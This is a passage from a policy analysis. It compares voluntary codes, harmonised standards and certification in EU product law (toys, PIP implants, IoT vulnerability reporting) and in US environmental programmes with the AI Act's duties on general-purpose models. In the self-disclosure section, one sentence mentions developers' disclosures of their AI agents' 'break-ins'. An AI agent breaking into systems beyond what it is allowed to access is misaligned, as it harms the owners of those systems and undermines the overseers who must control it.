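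## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The charger directive specifies the socket that a phone must have, but most EU product laws leave such technical details to voluntary standards. The EU has taken this approach since 1985, as the case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains. A manufacturer can follow the standard or meet the law by other means, and AI developers had a similar choice with the EU code. But following a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, which signing the EU code does not.

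### How a toy gets its CE mark

Take a rattle for a one-year-old. The EU's Toy Safety Directive says that parts of toys for children under three must be too large to swallow or inhale. Lawyers call this an essential requirement. It states the result that the manufacturer must achieve but gives no measurements. (A new regulation will replace the directive from August 2030, according to Eurofins' *Toys Hardlines Monthly Bulletin December 2025* (2025).)

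The European Commission then asks a European standards body to turn the requirement into tests. For toys this is CEN, a private organisation whose members are national standards institutes. Its experts wrote EN 71-1, under which a laboratory drops the rattle five times from 85 cm, then twists and pulls any part a child could grip. If a piece comes off, the tester puts it in a cylinder 31.7 mm wide, which represents a small child's throat. If the piece fits entirely inside, the rattle fails.

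The toy safety standard EN 71-1 creates a presumption of conformity only because the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must therefore presume that a rattle that passes the standard's tests meets the legal requirement on small parts. The presumption doesn't cover hazards outside the standard, such as lead in the paint, which has its own standard.

The manufacturer of a toy rattle can check it itself if it has applied cited standards that cover all the relevant hazards. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. If it departs from the standards, or none exists, it must first send a sample to a notified body, an organisation approved by a national government to assess products. For riskier products, such as breast implants, the law requires a notified body even if the manufacturer has applied the standards.

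The CE mark on a rattle is the manufacturer's own claim that it meets EU requirements, and no official has to see the toy before it goes on sale. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) warned consumers that the mark is not a quality label and that they cannot assume a product carrying it is safe.

Public authorities check products mainly after they go on sale, which is called market surveillance. They buy samples, test them, and can order a seller to withdraw or recall a product. These orders don't always keep a dangerous design off the market. Toy Industries of Europe's *Shopping Exercise 2025 report* (2025) found ten toys on online platforms that looked identical to ones that had failed its tests a year earlier, and all ten failed again. The main fault among the toys it tested in 2025 was small parts coming loose. The group represents established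 toy makers, who compete with these sellers, but an authority could easily repeat the tests.

### Why a voluntary standard has legal force

The leading judgment on the status of these standards is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court attributed the damage to pyrite in the rock and found that the rock did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur. Ireland's Supreme Court then asked whether the EU's court could interpret such a standard, given that a private body had written it.

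The Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference. The Commission had requested the standard in this case, set its scope and monitored the drafting. A product that met the standard could circulate throughout the EU, and national governments could not add requirements. The standard had these legal effects even though manufacturers could prove conformity by other means. Cuccuru's *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* argues that the ruling makes it possible for courts to become more involved in technical standards.

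The judgment also limited the presumption, which exists to let products circulate. In a dispute over a sales contract, the Irish courts did not have to presume that rock made to the standard was fit for its purpose. A supplier can therefore satisfy regulators by following a standard and still lose a contract case against a customer.

A manufacturer that does not follow a harmonised standard often has to pay for assessment by a notified body or prepare a longer technical justification. Most manufacturers therefore have good reason to follow the standard, or at least to say that they do. This leaves few companies that do not follow it to compare with those that do.

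### What product tests find

A rattle that actually passes EN 71-1 meets the small-parts requirement almost by definition. Shoppers, however, see only the CE mark. Because the law requires the mark on every toy, it can't help them predict which toys comply, just as a code signed by every company couldn't help predict which companies would comply. It is more useful to ask how often toys with the mark fail to meet the requirements.

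Authorities have tested many products, but the failure rates depend heavily on how they chose them.

| Products tested | How testers chose them | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toys from web shops outside the EU, 2021 | Authorities targeted a known problem | 88% for under-threes, 80% for older children |
| 571 products in the UK, 2024–25 | Local officials mostly picked products that had raised concerns | 81% |
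| 656 products in the EU, 2024 | Authorities typically chose by risk | 44% |
| Electric toys in the EU, 2021 | Authorities chose samples for a joint campaign | 25% |
| 700 products in the UK, 2021–22 | Buyers targeted popular products | 49%, including 12% with faults that could cause harm |

The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report*, the source of the 44% figure, states that its results are not statistically representative of the EU market. Failure rates ranged from 25% for babies' dummies to 100% for the 26 children's bicycles. The 287 failures include seven toy bicycles that passed the mechanical tests and failed only on warnings, markings or instructions.

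The two 2021 campaigns show how much failure rates depend on the choice of seller and product. The European Commission's *Toys from non-EU webshops* attributed its very high rates to continuing problems with online sellers outside the EU. The Commission's *Electric toys* reported a rate less than a third as high. Neither figure includes labelling, on which 52% of the electric toys failed.

The UK figures include labelling. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* covers goods that local officials chose largely because of safety concerns. Of the 138 toys included, 117 failed. The regulator had earlier tried to avoid this bias by testing popular products in 15 categories, from kettles to dolls. Its *Product Safety Baseline Compliance Research* (2023) found that 360 of the 700 products complied fully and 81 had faults that could cause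 harm. The regulator cautions that these results are not a national estimate, but they are the best of these figures for an ordinary shopper, and they suggest that dangerous faults are much rarer than the headline rates imply.

A product's test result can also depend on which edition of the standard is used. In the 2024 EU tests, all 22 high chairs that laboratories checked for harmful chemicals met the limits then in use, but three would have failed the stricter limits in a newer edition. Complying with one edition therefore doesn't show that a company is ready for the next.

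### Self-declared and independently certified products

If manufacturers' own declarations are often wrong, independent certification might predict compliance better. The companies that sell certification think so, and in 2022 their trade association, the TIC Council, took 120 electrical products from shop shelves in seven EU countries. All had a CE mark based on the manufacturer's own declaration, and none showed signs of independent certification. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), 85 of the 120 (71%) failed tests taken from the safety clauses of harmonised standards, and 28 (23%) had dangerous faults.

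The TIC Council ran this study, and its members would gain business from a law requiring more certification. Nemko is also a certification company. An outside laboratory did the tests, which makes the results more credible. The study may show that many self-declared products fail, but it cannot show that certified ones fail less often because it included none.

The British Safety Industry Federation's *Combatting Substandard PPE* (2026) has a similar weakness as evidence for a voluntary scheme. The federation, a trade body, runs a register of suppliers of safety gear such as helmets and harnesses. It tested products from unregistered suppliers and found that 82% failed on performance, certification, documents or markings. That high failure rate doesn't establish that registered suppliers do better.

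Gas appliances allow a rough comparison with self-certified products, because EU law requires a notified body to examine their design before sale. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reported on tests of 74 barbecues, stoves and camping cookers, of which 31 (42%) failed on performance and another 23 failed on documents or markings. Manufacturers may certify small electric heaters themselves, and 54% of those in the 2024 EU tests failed.

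The gap between 42% and 54% is at best slight evidence for certification. The products, tests and samples all differ, and some of the gas appliances may have reached the market without the legally required certificate. But a 42% failure rate shows that legally requiring independent examination doesn't ensure that the goods on sale are safe.

A proper comparison would require researchers to buy similar self-declared and certified products at random and have a laboratory test them without knowing which were certified. Even then, a lower failure rate for certified products could be a selection effect, because careful manufacturers may be more willing to pay a certifier.

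### The PIP breast implants

A product can also have a genuine certificate but differ from what the certifier approved. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants certified by TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. In 2010 French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

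TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess PIP's design documents and quality control system. Its inspectors visited the company eight times in ten years, always with advance notice, and did not test the implants or examine the company's business records. PIP could therefore show them a compliant process and use a different material the rest of the time.

PIP became insolvent, so patients sued the certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) describes the case of one of them, a German woman who received her implants in 2008 and later had them removed. Schmitt argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

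The court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, stress that the court saw protecting patients as the purpose of a notified body's role, but left national courts to decide whether a notified body that fails in its duties must compensate them.

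National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A French commercial court in Toulon held the certifier liable in 2013, even though PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts rejected similar claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A French appeal court sided with TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent in 2021.

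The fraud shows that a certificate is only as informative as the checks behind it, although one case can't establish how often certificates mislead. A certifier that announces its visits and reads only what the company gives it learns only how the company behaves when it expects an inspection. EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

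### Reporting security flaws in connected devices

There is a record of how makers of internet-connected cameras, speakers and doorbells behaved before and after a voluntary code became law. In October 2018 the UK government published a code of practice for these devices. One of its 13 guidelines was that manufacturers should provide a public channel for researchers to report security flaws. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, included the same measure in its standard EN 303 645 in 2020. The standard was voluntary and created no presumption of conformity under EU law.

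The UK made the reporting channel compulsory in April 2024 and introduced rules on default passwords and on stating how long a device will receive security updates. A manufacturer that meets the corresponding parts of EN 303 645 counts as complying, so the voluntary standard now has legal force there.

Panesar, Neve and colleagues have checked manufacturers' websites for these channels every year since 2018 (*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, 2026).

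| Year | Manufacturers with a reporting channel |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

Four years after the UK published its code, almost three quarters of the manufacturers still had no channel, although setting one up is cheap. The voluntary code and standard did not lead most of the industry to set one up.

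Part of the jump of nearly 12 percentage points in 2024 is probably a recovery from 2023, when the researchers greatly expanded their sample and the share fell, rather than an effect of the UK law. From 2022 to 2024, the share rose by about 4.5 points a year, compared with 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. Panesar and colleagues also see a continuing trend and no acceleration. The 40.5% figure is not a compliance rate, because the sample is global and companies that do not sell in Britain have no duty under the UK law.

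A narrower measure gives better evidence that the law changed behaviour. The UK rules also require manufacturers to say when someone who reports a flaw can expect a reply and updates. The share of manufacturers that had a reporting channel and gave some information about this timing rose to 21% in 2024, more than double the 2023 share, and reached 28% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the UK law by name.

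The retail evidence is more mixed. In 2025 the researchers checked the manufacturers of popular devices at six UK retailers and found that 86% had a reporting channel, up from 73% a year earlier. Every manufacturer checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had one. But in the United States, which had no equivalent national law, the share at three large retailers rose from 45% to 78%. Manufacturers may have adopted one policy worldwide because of the British law. The researchers also limited each retailer to 15 manufacturers in 2025, which may have removed some obscure brands from the American figures.

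Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025) found much higher adoption among smart-home manufacturers, with only 10 of the 75 surveyed lacking a dedicated security contact. As with the toys, the adoption rate depends at least as much on which companies are chosen as on the rules.

Early adopters did not always meet the new legal requirement in full. Panesar and colleagues found reporting channels but no information on timing at 63 manufacturers, including Apple, Amazon and Sony. Weber, which makes barbecues with wireless thermometers and seems to have adopted its policy because of the law, provided both. These findings are based on the researchers' reading of company websites, and no regulator has found Apple, Amazon or Sony in breach on this point. Still, a company that roughly follows a voluntary code can fall short of a more specific law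 that a latecomer meets by working from its text.

A company with a reporting channel can still use it poorly. Weber handled only 33% of reports within the times its reporting platform recommends, and Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, only 11%. The kitchen brand Tefal printed the web address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Outside researchers can find a missing web page in minutes, but usually only the person who sent a report can see that it went unanswered.

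Since 1 August 2025, EU radio equipment rules have required many connected devices to protect networks, personal data and payments. The Commission cited a set of harmonised standards, EN 18031, to support these rules, but with restrictions. For example, a device that lets its owner skip setting a password does not receive the presumption of conformity on that point, and its manufacturer must use a notified body. The Commission can therefore accept most of a standard while withholding the presumption of conformity from a clause it considers too weak.

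Manufacturers selling in the EU will also need a policy for handling reports of security flaws by December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. Panesar and colleagues criticise a draft standard for the Act because it would let a company use an ordinary customer-service address as its reporting channel. That clause could allow a company to comply without providing what legislators wanted, as the adaptor clause did for phone chargers.

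### Standards for AI

The AI Act relies on the same system for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety component in a machine. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, to write the supporting standards. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith reported that these were due by August 2025 but slipped to 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

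This delay was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) reports that the provisional deal of 7 May acknowledged the need for supporting standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Because of the postponement, nobody can yet test whether companies that adopt the voluntary standards early comply better with the binding duties.

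Legislators did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, although no harmonised standard yet covered those duties in December 2026. A developer therefore cannot gain a presumption of conformity by applying a standard, as a toy manufacturer can with EN 71-1.

As part of the 2024 EU programme, authorities wrote a handbook for inspecting products that have no standard of their own, such as soda machines and sensory swings. An inspector lists the product's risks, finds the most similar product that does have a standard, and works out which of that standard's tests apply and which hazards they miss. The method requires a similar product with established tests, which is much easier to find for a soda machine than for a general-purpose AI model.

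## Voluntary environmental programmes and inspection records

Large industrial plants in the United States have to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, and state and federal regulators record which plants are breaking clean-air law. These data cover thousands of plants, and researchers can use them to compare plants that joined voluntary environmental programmes with similar ones that did not. Researchers cannot yet make such a comparison for AI developers.

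### A chemical industry code without penalties

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Companies had to adopt the programme to belong to the association.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it did not require any particular level of performance. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have met it with a trivial reduction, such as using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's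 policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty, so companies were not marked down for being large or for making products that are also dirty for their competitors to make.

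Members tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry, and they also had slightly higher emissions than comparable non-members. The correlation between membership and relative emissions was only 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so membership was far too weak a signal to identify the dirty companies.

Most of the 1990 members had probably joined the association before it adopted Responsible Care, perhaps for its help with lobbying, so their membership is poor evidence about which companies the programme itself attracted. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but by a smaller margin.

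King and Lenox tested whether the programme changed anything by comparing emissions before and after it began. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than in 1987–89, while members' rate rose by less than 2 points.

This comparison accounts for some selection effects. For example, members having older plants throughout the period would not explain why the two groups' rates of improvement diverged after 1990. But the method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Responsible Care, and that the programme did not affect non-members. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn public attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve. If so, the comparison makes the programme look like a failure even though it did some good.

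A second test measured how quickly each company improved relative to its industry between 1990 and 1996. Members improved more slowly, by about a tenth of the usual variation between companies and years. A variant of this test compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, which removes the influence of any constant trait of a company, measured or not. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this comparison relied on little data. The evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it slowed it.

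Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Most of this pollution was presumably legal, so a company could have reduced its emissions slowly without breaking any law. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about compliance.

Responsible Care later changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

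### Adverse selection into weak programmes

Economists call it adverse selection when an arrangement attracts the participants who harm it most. In a voluntary programme, this happens when poor performers gain most from belonging and the organisers can't keep them out. King and Lenox describe such a programme as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike. After an accident, a member can cite its membership as evidence that it was following accepted practice, and this protection is worth more to a company that expects accidents.

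Clean companies have less to gain, because they share the programme's reputation with dirty ones. Some may still join. A company as large as DuPont, for example, suffers so much when the public distrusts the whole industry that it may support a common programme even if others contribute nothing. The members can include industry leaders protecting their reputation and poor performers using the programme to hide their record, and an outsider can't tell which a company is from its membership alone. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the industry as a whole often bears the cost when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to leave the work to others.

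Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this idea in 2003 by comparing four trade associations' programmes. They found that dirtier companies were more likely to join programmes with no credible threat of expulsion, and that such a threat could attract cleaner companies. Because the study covered only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain the pattern, but it fits what happened in Responsible Care.

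Governments can create the same problem by making a programme too easy to join. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) argues that joining identifies good companies only if bad ones would find it too expensive to imitate them. In its WasteWise programme, the EPA told companies, "The amount of time and money you invest is up to you!" A company could join by filling in a brief online form and then invest nothing. In another programme, Performance Track, the EPA gave members draft press releases and congratulatory letters for state governors to sign, whatever results the companies achieved. Such offers probably attract more members, but they also make membership less informative.

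### ISO 14001 and clean-air law

ISO 14001 has much more demanding requirements. The International Organization for Standardization, a body of national standards institutes, launched this environmental management standard in 1996. A facility must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and set up a way to correct problems. It can declare that it meets the standard, but certification requires an outside audit, then another each year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

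*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had a certificate by December 2001. The study measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 for which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. This outcome is much more relevant than emissions to whether voluntary commitments predict legal compliance.

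On average, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified facilities 12.5%. The gap is about eight days over two years, and with only 151 certified facilities it could easily be due to chance. These figures also conflict with the paper's summary table, which gives 11.4% as the average for all 3,709 facilities, an impossible result if the uncertified 96% averaged 12.5%.

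In their main result, which adjusts for differences between the facilities, Potoski and Prakash estimate a much larger effect. Certification reduced time out of compliance by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or about 56 days over the two years, with a range of uncertainty from about 1 to 14 points.

The estimate is so much larger than the simple gap partly because the researchers adjusted for which facilities sought certification. They first estimated how likely each facility was to seek it, using its size, industry, emissions, inspections, past compliance and neighbourhood. They then estimated its later compliance, allowing for unmeasured traits that might affect both certification and compliance. Suppose managers sought certification because they knew their equipment was getting old. Without certification, their plants would have had more violations than similar plants, so a simple comparison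 would understate its benefit. The results showed a pattern of this kind. Adding the 7.7 points back to the certified facilities' average implies that they would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the certificate, a considerably higher rate than among facilities that never sought one.

To separate the two influences, the researchers needed a variable that affected compliance only by influencing the decision to join. They chose the amount of toxic emissions, arguing that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not quantities. This is questionable, because a plant with high emissions may have more equipment that can fail and more permit conditions to break. The researchers say the result doesn't depend on this choice, but without it the model relies on an assumption about how the unmeasured traits are distributed, which is at least as hard to check.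 They also report that simpler models found an effect in the same direction, which makes the existence of a benefit more believable than its exact size.

The study has two further limitations. It counted a facility certified late in 2001 as certified for all of 2000 and 2001, so some of the good conduct credited to certification came before it. That earlier conduct could reflect preparation for the audit or the kind of company that applies. The study also accounted for inspections in 1995 and 1996 but not in 2000 and 2001. If regulators visited certified facilities less often, they would have found fewer violations there even if nothing had improved. One Wisconsin official told the researchers that few regulators would give certified facilities "an auto pass", which suggests that any relaxation was limited.

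The difference between 1.1 and 7.7 points matters when using a voluntary commitment as a predictor. If the larger figure is right, certification improved compliance considerably, but a regulator could learn almost nothing from it about which plants were complying, because facilities with worse prospects had been more likely to seek it. A code can therefore improve compliance even when its membership list is of little use to inspectors.

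A plant's past record was a much better predictor. Other things being equal, a plant that had been out of compliance throughout 1995 and 1996 spent a larger share of 2000 and 2001 out of compliance than a plant with a clean record, by about 28 percentage points.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Before the EPA issued its Audit Policy in 1995, some firms that audited themselves received large fines for problems that regulators might never have discovered, as Pfaff and Sanchirico explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). Under the policy, which the EPA revised in 2000, a company that discovers, reports and corrects a violation can have its penalty reduced or waived. The studies below concern companies that also committed to monitor themselves systematically.

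*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies carry out commitments to regulate themselves, using data on American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

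These results suggest that regular government inspection makes a company's promise more reliable, because the company knows that someone may check. But a direct threat can produce a promise from a company that only wants the threat to end. An earlier article, Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures. Government pressure can therefore lead more companies to come forward while making their commitments less dependable.

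Because these companies had all made the same kind of promise, the study avoids some problems of comparing members with non-members. But inspectors don't choose plants at random. They may visit large, well-known plants more often, and those plants may also have better compliance staff. Some of the apparent effect of inspection could therefore come from differences between plants that existed before the inspections.

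### When a company reports its own violations

The published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examines whether voluntary disclosure is a sign that a company is policing itself effectively. Toffel and Short found that companies which reported violations and committed to self-policing later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators treated disclosure as a good sign and moved enforcement resources away from these companies, which the researchers concluded was justified.

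That relief makes the improvement in compliance harder to interpret, because fewer inspections alone can produce a cleaner record. Better environmental performance is useful evidence because it is less likely to result from fewer inspections. In the 2008 version, for example, Toffel and Short found fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

Timing is another possible problem. A company may report violations after an unusually bad year, and the next year will often be better even if the company changes nothing. Comparing it with companies that had an equally bad year but disclosed nothing would remove most of this effect. It would be harder to account for a new manager who both disclosed old violations and replaced the faulty equipment, in which case disclosure would predict improvement without causing it.

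The 2008 version found that disclosure predicted improvement only among facilities that already had clean records. Regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of facilities that disclosed but had worse records, and they seem to have been right to consider a company's history as well as its disclosure.

Potoski and Prakash, by contrast, thought that certification helped facilities with past violations more, because the estimated benefit was 7.7 points for all facilities but 6.5 points for those with perfect records. This difference of about one point is well within the margin of error, so it does not seriously challenge the finding about self-policing.

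A self-disclosed violation is therefore not a sign that a company complies less than competitors that have disclosed nothing. Detection bias alone can give the company that looks hardest for problems the worst public record, and Toffel and Short's results suggest that such a company is also more likely to improve. The same caution applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of their agents' break-ins.

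Disclosure doesn't cancel the violation, however, and how good a sign it is depends on what the company admits. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy concerned reporting and record-keeping. They suggest that some companies might disclose minor faults to discourage inspections or distract regulators from more serious ones. A company also gives up less by admitting something that was about to become public anyway. Disclosing a serious violation that nobody else was likely to find is the most convincing evidence that a company's internal checks work and that its managers act on what they find.

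Legal protection for companies that audit themselves does not necessarily improve compliance. About half the facilities in the ISO 14001 study were in states that gave such companies immunity or kept their audits confidential. These facilities spent about 6 percentage points more time out of compliance than those in other states. The states may have passed these laws because compliance was already poor, so Potoski and Prakash do not treat the laws as the cause.

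### Audits, expulsion and inspection

The three programmes differed in who checked the members and what happened to those that fell short.

| Programme | Who checked members | Consequence of falling short | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | The companies themselves | Expulsion in theory, never used | Members started dirtier and improved no faster |
| ISO 14001, 2000–01 | Outside auditors, every year | No clear penalty apart from the risk of failing recertification | Better legal compliance after adjusting for selection |
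| EPA Audit Policy | Government inspectors | Ordinary legal penalties for violations the company did not disclose | Disclosers improved, especially those with clean records |

Outside audits are the most obvious difference between Responsible Care and ISO 14001, and Potoski and Prakash's interviewees thought audits discouraged companies from neglecting the standard. But the two studies also measured different things, in different industries and years, so we can't tell from these two programmes which of the many differences mattered. The contrast might have been smaller if King and Lenox had examined legal compliance, or if Potoski and Prakash had examined emissions.

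Certification is also limited evidence of good conduct. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) examines ISO-certified firms in China. These firms chose how fully to follow the standards based on their capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. Firms with the same certificate could therefore behave quite differently. An auditor who comes once a year may have less influence than a large customer who checks more often and can cancel an order.

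There is less evidence on expulsion. Responsible Care had the power to expel members but did not use it, and this did not keep poor performers out. Lenox and Nash's comparison suggests that a credible threat of expulsion can. ISO 14001 seems to have improved compliance without a clear system of penalties, although a company that failed its annual audit risked losing a certification it had paid a lot to obtain. Expulsion also requires someone to notice that a member has fallen short, so it is unlikely to work without independent checks.

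Active inspection by the state has better support, because Short and Toffel found its influence among companies that had made the same kind of commitment. A government regulator also stood behind the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Rees called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave it assessments of plants, and the regulator then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between them, so the regulator may not fully explain the institute's success.

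Some findings don't fully fit these conditions. The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to reduce releases of selected chemicals, and Potoski and Prakash cite a 1999 study by Khanna and Damon which found that releases fell significantly after companies joined. Anyone could check the programme's results in the public emissions data, which may have partly served as an audit. Toffel and Short list a later study of 33/50, by Vidovic and Khanna, among those that found little connection between participation and improvement. Electric utilities that promised the government they would limit their carbon dioxide emissions did no better than those that made no promise.

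Auditing has not always improved legal compliance either. Evans, Liu and Stafford reported in 2011 that it had no significant influence on long-term compliance with hazardous-waste law among a sample of Michigan facilities. This finding does not contradict the clean-air results, because waste and air pollution fall under different rules, but it is a reason not to assume that those results apply to every kind of duty.

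Reviews of the wider literature are mostly discouraging. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Darnall and Sides concluded that participants "do not improve their environmental performance over nonparticipants". Toffel and Short reached a similar view of most self-regulation, but noted that some studies of monitored and certified programmes had found improvements. Lim and Prakash (2014) still called the evidence inconclusive, but cited work linking ISO 14001 to lower emissions as well as better compliance. An average across all programmes combines those a company can join by filling in a form with those that require an audit every year, so it is a poor guide to any particular programme.

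## How duties on AI models differ from product safety duties

In many of the cases outside AI, such as phone sockets and clean-air violations, an inspector could say whether a company had met its legal duty. The AI Act's safety duties seldom allow such a clear answer. The product cases can inform expectations about AI developers only to the extent that the two kinds of duty are alike.

### The AI Act as product safety law

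Much of the Act is ordinary product safety law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes it as a module of the EU's existing product framework and says it inherits that framework's machinery "by design". For example, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance applies to AI systems as if they were products. Providers of high-risk AI must identify risks, apply controls and accept the remaining risk that they judge acceptable, which a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". The post argues that the Act makes sense when read as product safety law.

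AI developers also assess themselves, as toy makers do. EU product law normally leaves this assessment to the manufacturer, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). By contrast, a public authority assesses a new medicine before it goes on sale.

Many critics of the product approach worry about rights. Ződi, in *The EU AI Act*, contrasts the toy directive's physical and chemical limits with the AI Act, which contains almost no quantified criteria. Ződi argues that nobody can set a numerical limit for discrimination because courts work out what fundamental rights mean case by case. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) adds that methods for managing risks to rights are less mature than those for health and safety. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with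 fundamental rights can fail if the Act ignores their structural differences.

Ződi nevertheless considers rules set in advance "perfectly appropriate" for risks to health, safety and the environment. That reasoning seems to favour the product approach for the most capable models, where the main worry is large-scale harm. The EU code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. But safety risks can be as hard to measure as risks to rights, and loss of control, for example, has no simple test like the drop tests used on physical products.

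Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, agree that the core of the Act regulates AI systems as products, like lifts or children's toys. But they argue that the rules on general-purpose models depart from this approach, because legislators added them to a bill drafted before ChatGPT existed. Product law assumes that an item has an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. These models also need no conformity assessment, and the AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises their providers. The comparison with product safety law is therefore weakest for the duties that the EU code covers.

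### The duties compared

| | Toys | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Mostly known in advance, such as choking | Partly known, as new abilities can emerge after testing |
| What the law requires | A result: no part that a small child could swallow | Mostly a process: assess the risks and reduce them |
| Who sets the threshold | Legislators and standards bodies | Largely the developer |
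| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Yes, on a toy from a shop | In part, often only with the developer's help |
| How harm comes to light | Authorities' tests, complaints, injuries | Largely through the developer's own reports |
| Does the item change after sale? | Rarely | Often |
| Companies and regulators | Many makers, authorities in every member state | Perhaps 5 to 15 developers, one main regulator |
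| What a recall achieves | Shops stop selling the toy and some buyers return it | It can end access to a hosted model, but not to copies of published weights |

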